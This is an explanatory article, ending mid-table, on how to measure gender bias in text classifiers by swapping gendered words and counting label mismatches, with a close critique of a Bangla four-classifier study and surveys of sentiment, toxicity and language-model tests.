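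Pairs with matching labels don't affect the statistic, so a split of 400 to 128 gives 140 whether the test contained 7,057 pairs or 700,000. Effect size therefore needs a separate measure. The simplest is (c − b) / N, the difference between the shares of female and male versions that the classifier labels toxic. For this split, the difference is 3.9 percentage points with 7,057 pairs but only 0.04 points with 700,000.

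In a real example from medicine, Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, had five language models assign emergency patients to one of five urgency levels, using 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions that differed in gender and first name. The ratio in the table is the number of mismatches in which the female version received the less urgent level, divided by the number in which the male version did.

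| Model | Mismatch rate | Female-to-male ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.98 to 1.27 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 1.90 to 2.44 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 0.82 to 1.03 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 0.87 to 0.98 |

DeepSeek and Mistral have almost the same mismatch rate, but DeepSeek treated the woman as the less urgent case about twice as often as the man, while Mistral's mismatches were split nearly evenly between the two directions. Nemotron had by far the most mismatches, and slightly more of them went against the male version than the female one. Its ratio is the same as Mistral's, but only Nemotron's interval excludes 1, because its ratio is estimated from more than three times as many mismatches.

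An even split is also limited evidence of fairness, because opposite biases can cancel in the total. A toxicity classifier could be harsher on women in comments about housework and harsher on men in comments about crime. Counting mismatches separately for each subject can reveal this, but each count is smaller, which makes a bias harder to detect. A tester who checks twenty subjects at the 5% level should also expect about one false alarm.

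### Classifiers that nearly always give the same label

A classifier that gives every comment the same label, whether "toxic" or "not toxic", is useless for moderation but has no mismatches, which is a perfect result on a mismatch count.

The problem also affects classifiers that rarely use one of the labels. Each mismatch contains exactly one toxic label, so there cannot be more mismatches than toxic labels. If a classifier labels 1% of texts toxic, counting both versions of every pair, its mismatch rate cannot exceed 2%. Suppose another classifier labels 100 texts toxic in a test of 10,000 pairs, and all 100 are female versions whose male counterparts are labeled non-toxic. Every toxic label depended on gender, yet the mismatch rate is only 1%.

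Prabhakaran and colleagues used a measure that avoids much of this difficulty. Their label distance leaves out the texts that are non-toxic in both versions. For a gender swap it would be

label distance = (b + c) / (a + b + c)

In the example above, the label distance is 100 / 100, or 100%. If the classifier had also labelled both versions toxic in 4,000 other pairs, the distance would be about 2.4%, while the mismatch rate would still be 1%. In their own test with names, the distance ranged from about 10% to 40% depending on the threshold. It stayed high at high thresholds even though high-scoring comments shifted less. One likely reason is that few comments score that high, so each changed label makes up a larger share of the total. The measure does not help with a classifier that labels nearly everything toxic, because the number of pairs with both versions labelled toxic is then very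 large.

Wang and Song's results include a milder case, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which changed its label between groups in only 0.9% of the hateful templates, the lowest rate of their four models. It also had the lowest balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences), though its 0.953 was close to the best model's 0.966. It wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quote hate speech to challenge it. A model that flags text readily tends to look consistent on hateful sentences, so a mismatch rate should appear next to the classifier's accuracy and the share of texts it gives each label.

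### Why rates from different tests cannot be ranked

Joy and colleagues' four Bangla rates range from 0.46% for sarcasm to 7.48% for toxicity. Each rate comes from a different classifier and a different collection of comments, and several things besides gender bias affect it, so the rates don't show that the toxicity classifier is about sixteen times as biased as the sarcasm classifier.

How to interpret a mismatch rate depends partly on how often the classifier uses each label. A classifier that labelled each text toxic at random, independently and with probability p, would produce mismatches in 2p(1 − p) of pairs. That is 50% when p is one half and about 4% when p is 2%. A mismatch rate of 4% is therefore low for a classifier that labels half of all texts toxic, but no better than random labelling for one that labels 2% toxic. The number of labels also matters. With five equally common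 labels, random labelling gives 80% mismatches.

The texts and the edits also differ between tests. A comment with four gendered words changes more under a swap than a comment with one, and a collection with many borderline remarks has more scores near the threshold. TensorFlow's tutorial reports flip rates of about 13% for comments about women and 14% for comments about men, but it deletes gender terms instead of swapping them. These rates also don't show the direction of the flips, because each rate counts flips in both directions.

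The term "flip rate" can refer to different calculations. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) defines it as the share of original texts for which at least one edited version receives a different label. This rate tends to rise with the number of versions per text. If each of six versions had an independent 5% chance of a different label, 26% of the texts would count as flipped, compared with 5% of the pairs of original and edited text. Lohia treats a higher flip rate as a sign that the editing method is better at finding unfairness. However, some of the edits also replace words such as "polite" with their opposites, turning "He is a polite white man" into "She is a rude black woman", so a different label could be justified.

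Two classifiers can be compared fairly if they label the same pairs for the same task. McNemar's test can also be used for this comparison. The tester counts the pairs that are mismatches only for classifier A and the pairs that are mismatches only for classifier B, then tests whether the two counts differ. Young and Matthews compared their models this way, with a stricter significance threshold because they made 20 comparisons. The result shows which classifier changes its labels more often under the swap, but a classifier that gives every text the same label would still have no mismatches.

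### What a report should state

A mismatch count is much easier to interpret when a report gives:

- the number of pairs tested, how many the tester dropped and why, and whether N counts pairs or original texts;
- all four cells of the male-against-female table, along with the number of pairs that mention both genders;
- the threshold, the mismatch rate at a few other thresholds, and the average score shift with and without signs (or, for a language model that gives only a label, the exact prompt);
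- a 95% interval for the rate and for the direction, calculated by original text if one text has several swapped versions;
- the classifier's accuracy and how often it uses each label;
- whether the swap changed names as well as gendered words. For Gemini, Young and Matthews found a ratio of 1.34 when they changed both and 1.00 when they changed only the gender words;
- how often the label changes when the same text goes through the classifier twice. For Gemini this was about 0.4%, measured on 500 descriptions through a different online service from the main test;
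- the mismatch rate for harmless rewording. In a medical test in *Compared to What?*, answers changed for 14.9% of gender swaps and 14.1% of paraphrases.

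## A test of four Bangla classifiers

The Bangla study that supplied the comment about the husband reports only some of these things. Joy and colleagues first published it in November 2024 and revised it in April 2026 for the Findings of ACL, a companion volume to the main computational linguistics conference. They made 31,537 swapped pairs from four collections of comments, ran each collection through a different ready-made classifier, and found 1,316 mismatches.

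The 2026 version has a new title and a new training method, RandSymKL, for making the two labels match. In the abstract, the researchers describe the pairs as "preserving semantic content" and the test as an evaluation of "gender-driven prediction shifts". The first phrase is accurate only if a swap leaves the meaning unchanged, and the second only if gender causes the mismatches. The researchers have released the datasets and code, so outsiders can check both. The counts and corrections below are from the 2024 version.

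### The comments

Joy and colleagues used four existing collections and kept the original labels. Sazzed had published the sentiment texts, Lora and colleagues the sarcasm comments, Belal and colleagues the toxicity comments, and Romim and colleagues the hate-speech comments.

| Task | Texts in the source | Labels in the source | Texts kept | Average words | Average gender terms | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
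| Sentiment | 11,807 | 8,500 positive, 3,307 negative | 4,857 | 19.7 | 1.5 | 4,957 |
| Sarcasm | 25,636 | half sarcastic, half not | 9,589 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 4,677 |
| Toxicity | 16,073 | 8,488 toxic, 7,585 not | 7,057 | 18.3 | 1.6 | 4,695 |
| Hate speech | 30,000 | 10,000 hateful, 20,000 not | 10,034 | 25.9 | 2.1 | 5,343 |

Crowd workers labelled the comments in the hate-speech collection and an expert verified the labels, according to Romim and colleagues in *Hate Speech detection in the Bengali language* (2020). In the toxicity collection, annotators also sorted each toxic comment into one or more of six classes: vulgar, hate, religious, threat, troll and insult, according to *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2024). Hate speech therefore counts as toxic in that collection, along with a lot of milder abuse.

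A program kept only the texts that contained at least one word from a dictionary of gendered terms, such as "brother", "wife" or "actress". That left between a third and 44% of each collection. Bangla uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so the filter would discard a comment such as "Mehjabin is useless, she never answers", although any reader knows that Mehjabin is a woman. The test therefore misses many comments that indicate gender only through a name.

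### The dictionary and the case of "dada"

The dictionary has 573 pairs of masculine and feminine words, which Joy and colleagues collected from the internet and Bangla grammar books. Most pairs are predictable, such as "chele" (son) and "meye" (daughter). The program split each text into words, looked them up in the dictionary and replaced those it found with their counterparts.

Some words have several counterparts, and "dada", which can mean an elder brother or a grandfather, is the hardest case in the paper. One example comment means roughly "You're right, dada, I think there's something wrong with his head". If "dada" means a grandfather here, the counterpart is "dadi", a grandmother. If it means a brother, the counterpart is "didi", a sister, or "boudi", a brother's wife. The program couldn't determine which meaning was intended, so it generated all three versions.

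It is unclear what happened to the extra versions. In every dataset, the published number of swapped texts equals the number of originals. The researchers may have kept only one version of each text, which would have meant choosing, for example, between a sister and a grandmother. Or they may have repeated the original once for each version, in which case some of the pairs are not independent.

The choice also matters because kinship words can indicate religion and generation as well as gender. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (Das, Guha and Semaan, 2025) explains that names and kinship terms in Bangla often reveal whether somebody was born into a Hindu or a Muslim community. "Dada" for a brother is mainly Hindu usage, as are "didi" and "boudi". Muslims more often use "dada" for a paternal grandfather and "dadi" for a paternal grandmother.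 Replacing "dada", when it refers to a Hindu brother, with "dadi" therefore changes the person's gender, generation and probably religion.

The writer of the comment agrees with "dada" and says that somebody else has something wrong in the head. That other person appears only as "unar", which means "his" or "her", so all four versions insult someone of unknown gender. If a classifier labelled the "didi" version toxic and the "dada" version harmless, it would be reacting to the gender of someone the comment doesn't insult.

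Many of the feminine entries are also much rarer than the masculine ones. The dictionary turns "police" into "woman police", "poet" into "woman poet" and "lawyer" into "woman lawyer", although the first word of each pair is the normal Bangla term for either gender. The test therefore treats a complaint about the police as a text about a man and changes it into a complaint about policewomen. Kohankhaki and colleagues found the same markedness problem in templates. Some odder pairs probably came from grammar books. "Kukur", the ordinary word for a dog and a common insult, becomes "kukuri", which hardly anyone would type, and a masculine word for a river becomes the feminine one. The dictionary also contains insults, such as "haramjada" ("bastard") and its feminine form "haramjadi".

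### Names

Swapping only the dictionary words leaves names unchanged. The program first turned "Sister Tisha can write very beautiful poems" into "Brother Tisha can write very beautiful poems". A second program, trained to recognise names in Bangla text, then found "Tisha", which was replaced with "Ashraf" in the final version.

The replacement names come from a list of 30 male and 30 female names. The list is almost evenly split between Hindu names, such as Kartik, Pratik, Lakshmi and Durga, and Muslim names, such as Abdullah, Nazrul, Ayesha and Farhana.

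If the program picked replacements at random, about half of the swaps would have changed the religion associated with the name as well as its gender. In the two published examples with names, Tisha's and one in which a performer called Tanjin becomes Sadman, the replacement is a Muslim man's name. Two examples are too few to show how the program usually picked names.

Replacing a name can also remove information that a classifier uses. Tanjin appears in a comment about a television drama, and a classifier may have been trained on many admiring posts that name popular performers. The replacement, "Sadman", comes from a list and has no such association with television drama. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that a public figure's name can change a toxicity score even when the gender stays the same.

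### What the annotators corrected

The researchers recruited four undergraduates to check the results, choosing them from ten candidates with a 50-question test on converting gender terms, correcting spelling and identifying names. Each student corrected one dataset after every step.

They found 28 gendered words that were missing from the dictionary and added them. In another 397 cases, the program left a gendered word unswapped. The examples suggest that word endings were the main difficulty. Bangla attaches endings to nouns for the plural, the possessive and the object of a verb, so a dictionary that lists "bou" (wife) will not match "bouke", the form used in "he hit his wife".

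In 548 cases, the program converted a word wrongly. One original says roughly that men are victims of patriarchy and are therefore in jail and on remand. The Bangla for "in jail" is "jele", which is also the word for a fisherman. The program found "jele" in its dictionary and replaced it with "fisherwoman", or in another attempt with "fisherman's wife". "Khan" caused similar errors, since it is a surname as well as a polite way to say "eat".

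The last 749 corrections concerned names. The name recogniser flagged ordinary words as names, missed possessives such as "Mehjabiner" ("Mehjabin's"), and did not connect "Nisha" with "Nishu", a different spelling for the same person.

Not counting the 28 dictionary entries, the annotators made 1,694 corrections, more than the 1,316 mismatches the classifiers later produced. Without these corrections, the mismatch counts would have meant very little. We don't know how many errors remain, because only one person read each dataset and there was no second reading to compare. The hate-speech annotator had about 260,000 words to check. If 1% of the pairs in that dataset were still faulty, that would be 100 pairs, compared with 525 mismatches.

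The annotators corrected gender terms and names. Each swapped version kept the original's label, so the test assumes that swapping gender never changes the correct label.

### The four classifiers

For this part of the study, Joy and colleagues used four publicly available models without training them further. Each has 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, far fewer than current chatbots have. Two are variants of BERT, which learns a language by guessing hidden words. The other two are variants of ELECTRA, which learns by spotting words that another program has replaced.

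The sentiment classifier, BanglaBERT-Sentiment, is an ELECTRA model trained on sentiment data from Hasan and colleagues. BanglaSARC, also an ELECTRA model, was trained to detect sarcasm on a collection by Apon and colleagues. The toxicity classifier, one-for-all-toxicity, is a BERT model whose training data cover 13 kinds of toxicity in 55 languages. The hate-speech classifier, Abusive-MuRIL, starts from a BERT model trained on text in 17 Indian languages, including text in Latin letters. *Data Bootstrapping Approaches to Improve Low Resource Abusive Language Detection* (2022) describes how its developers then trained it to detect abuse.

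So each classifier was trained on one collection and tested on another. Hasan's and Sazzed's annotators may have meant different things by "negative", and "abusive" is broader than "hateful". A classifier may therefore have low confidence in its labels for many of the comments, and low-confidence labels change easily.

Small models are still worth testing in Bangla. *LLM-Based Multi-Task Bangla Hate Speech Detection* (2026) compared small and large language models and found that the large ones, after extra training on the task, rival BanglaBERT, a small model trained on Bangla. The study concludes that training on text from the relevant culture remains crucial.

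### The counts

| Task | Pairs | Mismatches | Mismatch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 4,857 | 218 | 4.5% | 3.9% to 5.1% |
| Sarcasm | 9,589 | 45 | 0.5% | 0.3% to 0.6% |
| Toxicity | 7,057 | 528 | 7.5% | 6.9% to 8.1% |
| Hate speech | 10,034 | 525 | 5.2% | 4.8% to 5.7% |

The intervals come from applying the usual formula to the published counts. Even on the reading most favorable to the classifiers, swapping gender changed some of their predictions.

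Joy and colleagues mark each example pair "biased" if the two labels differ and "unbiased" if they match. One unbiased pair consists of the question "The mother is older or the daughter is older? Hard question" and a version with a father and son. BanglaSARC labelled both non-sarcastic. The question could well be a joke about a youthful mother, in which case the classifier missed the joke in both versions and the pair was still marked unbiased. The very low mismatch rate for sarcasm may likewise mean only that BanglaSARC gives nearly every comment the same label.

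### Which gender received the harsher label

The paper does not report how many mismatches went against each gender. In all three pairs it prints as examples of bias, the female version appears to get the worse label. In the sentiment pair, the classifier labelled the comment about Sister Tanjin neutral and the one about Brother Sadman positive. In the hate-speech pair, it flagged only the remark about a "crazy woman". Three chosen examples are weak evidence of how all 1,316 mismatches split between the genders.

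The third example, the comment about the husband, may not go in that direction. The published translation says the husband changed "after a few days", but the Bangla phrase "koyekdin por por" means "every few days". The sentence is closer to "That's why she changes husbands every few days", except that Bangla leaves out the "she". If that is right, the original mocks a woman for remarrying, and the swapped version mocks a man who keeps changing wives. The classifier labelled the swapped version toxic, so it gave the harsher label to the remark about a man. A directional count that sorted texts by the gendered word would record the opposite, because the swapped version contains the word for "wife".

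Other Bangla classifiers do not all favour the same gender, so knowing that a model reacts to gender does not show which one it favours. Das and colleagues trained two language models on each of 19 Bangla datasets, which gave 38 sentiment models, and compared each model's scores for different identities. Male identities received significantly more positive scores in 61% of the models, and female identities did in 24%.

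Das and colleagues found that 61% of the same models favoured Muslim identities and 24% favoured Hindu ones, so most of the models also reacted to religion. If a swap from the name lists turns Lakshmi into Abdullah and the sentiment label improves, the change of religion is as good an explanation as the change of gender. The simplest check would be to replace Lakshmi with Ayesha, which changes only the religion, and count how often the label changes.

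### A label that is never correct

Sazzed's sentiment texts are all positive or negative, so the classifier is always wrong when it outputs "neutral", as it did for the text about Sister Tanjin. The correct label for that text is presumably positive, because the Bangla slang that the published translation renders as "blew it" is praise.

Another of the paper's tables shows this effect. It gives the share of mismatches in which the classifier labeled the original correctly and the share in which it labeled the swapped version correctly. If there were only two possible labels, one version in every mismatched pair would have to be correct, and the shares would add up to 100%. For sentiment they add up to about 73%, so in roughly 27% of the mismatches, or about 59 pairs, neither version was labeled correctly. In those pairs, the classifier probably called one version neutral and gave the other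 the wrong one of the two remaining labels.

Neutral labels must also occur in some of the other mismatches, like the one about Tanjin. A change from neutral to positive is smaller than one from negative to positive, but both add one to the count. Merging or dropping the neutral labels would change the mismatch rate, even with the same classifier and pairs.

### Why the original was correct so often

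The hate-speech figures are more puzzling. Of the 525 mismatched pairs, the classifier labelled the original correctly in 437 (83.23%) and the swapped version correctly in 88 (16.76%). McNemar's statistic for this split is 232, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Over all 10,034 pairs, the swap lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points.

A gender bias alone need not produce such a gap. Suppose that a classifier is unsure about some comments and calls them hateful only if they mention a woman. There are four kinds of mismatch:

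| Original comment | Label on the original | Label on the swapped version | Correct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, about a woman | hateful | not hateful | original |
| Harmless, about a man | not hateful | hateful | original |
| Hateful, about a man | not hateful | hateful | swapped |
| Harmless, about a woman | hateful | not hateful | swapped |

If all four kinds are equally common, the prediction for the original text is correct in half of the mismatches, even though all of them disfavor women. This holds if the collection is balanced by gender within each label and the swapped texts are interchangeable with real ones. A split of 83 to 17 means at least one of these conditions fails. The paper does not establish which, so the explanations below are inferences from its tables.

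The collection may be unbalanced. If most of its hateful comments are about women and most of its harmless ones are about men, mismatches in the first two rows of the table will be the most common, and the classifier will usually label the original comment correctly. It would then be relying on an association between women and abuse that happens to hold in the data, which would be a real gender bias of the kind that Dixon and colleagues traced to training examples. But to explain the whole gap, mismatches in the first two rows would have to outnumber those in the other two by about five to one.

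Clumsy wording could produce the gap without any gender bias. Suppose a classifier is correct on 83% of the originals and an odd phrase makes it change its label roughly at random. Then 83% of the changes will be from a correct label to a wrong one, because that share of the labels was correct to begin with. Phrases like "Kukuri" and "woman police" might have this effect, as might any errors the annotators missed. Hate-speech comments are also the longest of the four kinds and have the most gendered words, so the program was more likely to introduce errors in them.

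The classifier's training data may also have included some of the original comments. Its developers trained it on abusive Bangla comments, and Romim and colleagues had released their 30,000 comments for other researchers to use. If the two collections overlap, the classifier could have partly memorised the labels of the shared comments, and changing a few words would weaken the match with the memorised text. Comparing the collections would show whether they overlap.

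Finally, some of the 437 swapped versions counted as misclassified may have been classified correctly. Each kept the label of its original, so if changing the gender makes a hateful comment harmless, or the reverse, a correct classification is counted as an error.

With the released datasets, a tester could distinguish between several of these explanations by sorting the 525 mismatches by the gender in the original. If the classifier is harsher on women, the female version should receive the harsher label whether it is the original or the swapped text. If clumsy wording caused the mismatches, the classifier should do better on the originals than on the swapped versions, whichever gender the original mentions, and neither gender should consistently receive the harsher label. Memorised comments would produce the same pattern as clumsy wording, so the tester would first need to remove any comment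 that also appears in the classifier's training data.

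## Results for other sentiment, toxicity and hate-speech classifiers

Joy and colleagues counted changed labels but did not report which gender the changes favoured. Several tests of other classifiers measure how far the scores move and in which direction, with less emphasis on the labels.

### Sentiment

The first large test used programs that research teams had built for a 2018 contest on measuring emotion in English tweets. Each program scored tweets from 0 to 1 for anger, fear, joy, sadness or valence (how positive the writer's state of mind is). For *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) had the teams score a second file, which contained the template sentences of the Equity Evaluation Corpus, such as "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated". They explained the file's purpose only after the contest.

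The two hundred systems are 219 submissions from 50 teams, since most teams entered programs for several emotions. For each submission, the researchers made 1,584 comparisons between female and male versions. Most compared a phrase with its counterpart, such as "my mom" and "my dad". The rest compared the average score for 20 female first names with the average for 20 male ones. The table shows how many submissions gave one gender significantly higher scores.

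| Score | Higher for women | Higher for men | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Valence | 22 | 9 | 5 |

About three-quarters of the submissions (167 of 219) consistently scored one gender higher, but which gender depended on the emotion. Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out that the results fit some common stereotypes, such as women being more emotional and situations involving men being more frightening.

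The differences were small. Among submissions with a significant difference, the average shift was at most 0.03, although the largest shift for a single pair was 0.34. Submissions without a significant difference were often more erratic, but their large shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. For anger, their average shift was 0.042 when they scored the female version higher and 0.043 when they scored it lower, compared with 0.019 and 0.014 for submissions that gave women significantly higher anger scores. Most submissions without a significant difference also did badly on the tweets themselves, so they are poor examples of fair systems.

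Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested a simple program of their own that learned only from the words in the contest's training tweets. It tended to score sentences about men higher for anger, fear and sadness, and sentences about women higher for valence, so the tweets must have linked gendered words with particular emotions. But among the contest submissions, those that scored sentences about women higher for anger outnumbered those that scored sentences about men higher. The teams' other resources and learning methods could evidently reverse a bias in the training data as well as pass it on.

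In a smaller study, *Good Secretaries, Bad Truck Drivers?*, Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi (2019) compared three kinds of model on the same 800 plain statements, such as "This girl is a pilot". They made the statements by combining 20 male and 20 female noun phrases with 20 occupations. They trained all three models on phrases from film reviews and compared the average probability that each model gave to "positive".

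| Model | Accuracy on film reviews | Female minus male score |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts with logistic regression | 82.7% | +0.035 |
| BiLSTM, a network that reads words in sequence | 84.1% | +0.077 |
| BERT | 93.0% | −0.040 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The two simpler models favoured women, as did the training data, where the average sentiment was 0.599 for sentences with a female noun and 0.535 for those with a male noun. BERT was trained on the same reviews but favoured men. The researchers suggest that it may have acquired this bias during pretraining on a much larger body of general text.

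However, one of the 20 equally weighted noun pairs contributes about 0.02 of BERT's 0.04 difference. Averaged over the occupations, the score for "spinster" was 0.404 lower than for "bachelor". "Spinster" is insulting in a way that "bachelor" is not, so the low score may reflect what the word means to most readers. Without that pair, the average difference would be about −0.021.

The gap between female and male scores also varied by occupation. When the researchers replaced the occupation with "person", as in "This woman is a person", BERT scored the female versions 0.039 higher. It scored them 0.132 lower for flight attendants and 0.126 lower for bartenders. Among the occupations, BERT favoured women most for pilots. An average over 20 occupations therefore depends a good deal on which 20 the tester picks.

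Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, used real texts instead of templates. They made two versions of each of the 25,000 test reviews in a public collection of IMDB film reviews, one in which every gendered word from a list was female and one in which every such word was male. This gives each pair a clear male and a clear female version, even when the original review mentions both genders. The drawback is that a review of a film about a married couple may describe two husbands or two wives.

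The researchers built 63 classifiers from seven pretrained models in the BERT family. They used three word lists, with 5, 17 and 341 pairs, and three versions of the training reviews: unchanged, with the listed words removed, or with a male and a female copy of each review. They report a significant difference for 57 of the classifiers, which should leave six exceptions, but they list only five. Among those 57 classifiers, 41 gave higher scores to the male versions and 16 to the female ones.

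These shifts were tiny. Ignoring the sign, the average shift ranged from 0.0016 to 0.0172 on a scale from 0 to 1. One classifier's average signed shift was just 0.0002, yet it was highly significant because there were so many reviews. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 25,000 reviews can reveal a shift about 16 times smaller than 100 reviews can. Jentzsch and Turan warn that the significance levels are probably due in large part to the sample size and need not indicate a large effect.

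Removing or balancing the gendered words in the training reviews made no consistent difference to the shifts, but the choice of pretrained model did. Classifiers built on ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, had shifts about twice as large as those built on BERT, and within each family the larger model usually had the larger shifts. The researchers conclude that most of the bias came from pretraining, which fits the result for BERT in the occupation test.

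But some of the shift may come from classifiers reacting to any change of wording, which would explain two patterns in the results. Less accurate classifiers tended to have larger shifts (a correlation of −0.48 between accuracy and the average unsigned shift), and longer word lists, which change more words, also produced larger shifts in nearly every condition.

### Offensive language and toxicity

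Marcé and Poliak (2022), in *On Gender Biases in Offensive Language Classification Models*, tested whether classifiers treat a tweet as more offensive when a man appears to have written it. They added a phrase such as "Vanessa tweeted" or "Matthew tweeted" to the start of 860 English tweets, 240 of them offensive. Using 100 male names, 100 female names, and a few gender-neutral names and pronouns, they produced 182,320 texts.

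| Classifier | No name | Female name or pronoun | Male name or pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 24.8% | 26.1% | 26.6% |
| BiLSTM | 27.7% | 28.0% | 28.4% |
| BERT | 27.0% | 26.1% | 26.6% |

The percentages are the shares of tweets each classifier labelled offensive. All three flagged the male versions more often, by 0.35 to 0.49 percentage points. The difference was significant for the first classifier and BERT, but the researchers do not regard it as convincing evidence that gendered names change the labels. The significance tests also treated the copies as separate texts, although they all came from the same 860 tweets.

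For the first classifier, adding a name had a larger effect than the name's gender. The share of tweets it flagged was about 1.4 percentage points higher with a female name than without a name, and only another 0.5 points higher with a male name. The same was true of BERT's scores for the tweet "You are missing brains?", which fell from 0.839 to 0.755 with "Vanessa tweeted" in front of it. Changing "Vanessa" to "Matthew" moved the score by only 0.001.

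The two simpler classifiers may not have distinguished most of the names. For the missing-brains tweet, each gave the same score, to six decimal places, with Vanessa, Matthew or the gender-neutral Oakley. Over the whole test, 158 of the 212 names and pronouns had identical average effects on these classifiers, probably because the programs converted many names to the same code for an unknown word. If so, most of the male-female comparisons could not have found a gender bias. Of the 54 names and pronouns with different effects, 36 were male and 13 female, so the small excess for men may come from a few dozen words.

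BERT did distinguish the names, but only "Jesus" stood out as making tweets more offensive. Marcé and Poliak attribute this to the name's use as an exclamation. Replacing "Jesus" with a woman's name would therefore change more than gender.

The study of public figures by Prabhakaran and colleagues found much larger effects when the name belonged to the person a comment was about. The toxicity classifier they tested gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90, "I hate Katy Perry" 0.80, "I hate Taylor Swift" 0.74 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69. Replacing Justin Timberlake with Katy Perry lowers the score by 0.10, but replacing Katy Perry with Rihanna, another woman, lowers it by 0.11, so the first two scores alone don't show that the classifier is harsher on insults to men.

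Prabhakaran and colleagues put their full list of controversial names into real comments and found that the gap between the highest and lowest toxicity scores for the same comment averaged between 0.10 and 0.12. A typical pair of names would differ by less. Names of politicians and actors tended to raise the score more than names of musicians and athletes. The researchers used equal numbers of comments with male and female pronouns but did not report an average difference between male and female names. Their results show that this classifier reacted to names, but they do not show a gender bias in either direction.

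### Language models and newer tests

The Bengali audit by Das and colleagues, published in June 2025, is closer to the Bangla test. (Bengali and Bangla are the same language.) It used 25,396 pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender they mention, and 1,200 sentences that only imply a person's gender or religion. The sentences came from sources such as Wikipedia, classic literature and Bangladeshi law, so few resemble online comments.

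The researchers found that scores from 32 of their 38 sentiment models differed significantly by gender, mostly in favour of men. When they compared labels instead, they found a consistent difference in only 9. They suggest that comparing labels misses subtle differences, and recommend comparing scores for a more careful audit.

Their choice of test probably explains part of the gap. For the labels, they used a chi-square test, which compares the share of positive labels for women with the share for men but ignores which sentences form a pair. Suppose that, in 25,000 pairs, a model labels 12,500 male versions and 12,350 female versions positive. The chi-square statistic is about 1.8, well below the usual threshold of 3.84. But if only the male version is labelled positive in 200 pairs and only the female version in 50, McNemar's test, which uses only these mismatches, gives a statistic of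 90. A paired test might have found a gender difference in the labels of more than nine models.

In the audit, the direction also sometimes changed with the underlying language model. For four of the 19 training datasets, the model built on the multilingual mBERT and the one built on BanglaBERT significantly favoured opposite genders. The researchers found no link between the direction and the gender of the datasets' creators, but most of those who replied to their survey were men, which makes such a link hard to detect.

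Tests of language models that are prompted without special training for the task give weaker evidence. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, asked six models to pick the likely emotions of a person in a photograph from a list of 26, using only a caption of the photograph. The 1,000 captions were generated automatically, and each had a male, a female and a neutral version.

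GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLlama showed no significant difference between men and women for any emotion. GPT-4o mini showed a significant difference for "doubt/confusion", Mistral for "pleasure", and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model for "anticipation" and "sensitivity". These are four significant results from 155 tests, while 155 independent tests of unbiased models would produce about eight by chance at the 5% level. We would expect fewer here, because both versions share a caption and the chi-square test does not account for this. Even so, four results are too few to show that any particular model is biased.

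These results are also poor evidence that gender doesn't affect the models' answers. Herbert and colleagues compared how often each emotion appeared in total, not the two answers for each caption. If a model answered "happiness" only for the man in 100 captions and only for the woman in another 100, the totals would be equal, but a mismatch count would show 200 changed answers.

The researchers tried to teach Mistral that gender should not matter by adding two example captions to its prompt, one about a woman and one about a man, with the same emotions for both, but the number of emotions with a significant gender difference rose from one to five. Further training on 100 captions in both male and female versions left no significant differences, although there had been only one to begin with.

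In February 2026, *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* tested language models on hate speech, but its "mismatch" is different from the mismatch in a gender-swap test. The study keeps the comment the same and changes the identity the model is given in its instructions, for example by telling it that it is a female hate-speech annotator. It therefore tests whether a model's labels change when the model plays a woman, rather than when the comment is about a woman.

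The researchers collected 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, half of them hateful, and used 17 models to classify them with six labels. This table shows seven of the models. Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Model | Mismatch between "female" and "not female" annotator | Agreement with human labels as "female" annotator |
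|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 (3B) | 0.64% | 0.042 |
| Mixtral Instruct | 0.80% | 0.146 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.86% | 0.685 |
| LLaMA 3.3 (70B) | 2.76% | 0.751 |
| o1 | 6.59% | 0.649 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.35% | 0.594 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.74% | 0.242 |

The model with the lowest mismatch figure agreed with the human labels barely more than expected by chance, so its consistency means very little. Qwen was nearly as consistent and far more accurate. The figures do not show the direction of the mismatches, so they cannot show whether the models were stricter when answering as women.

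Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo have almost the same mismatch rate for gender, but the results for other identities in the study suggest different explanations. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate reached 31.45% when the annotator changed from a journalist to a non-journalist, and was about 30% for several other occupations and fields. Its labels seem to have changed with almost any change in the instructions. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, no other identity produced a rate above 7.12%, so gender seems to have had a special effect on its labels.

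All 17 models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026. A moderation system also has little reason to assign its model a gender. Wang and Song's 2026 test is closer to real moderation because it changed the group that a hateful sentence attacks. But it included no sentences about men, so it cannot show whether a model protects women better or worse than men.

### Directions and sizes compared

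Four of the studies measured whether sentiment models gave more positive scores to women or to men. For the 2018 contest, the table includes only the submissions that predicted valence.

| Test | Higher for women | Higher for men | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest systems, 2018 | 22 | 9 | 5 |
| Occupation sentences, 2019 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
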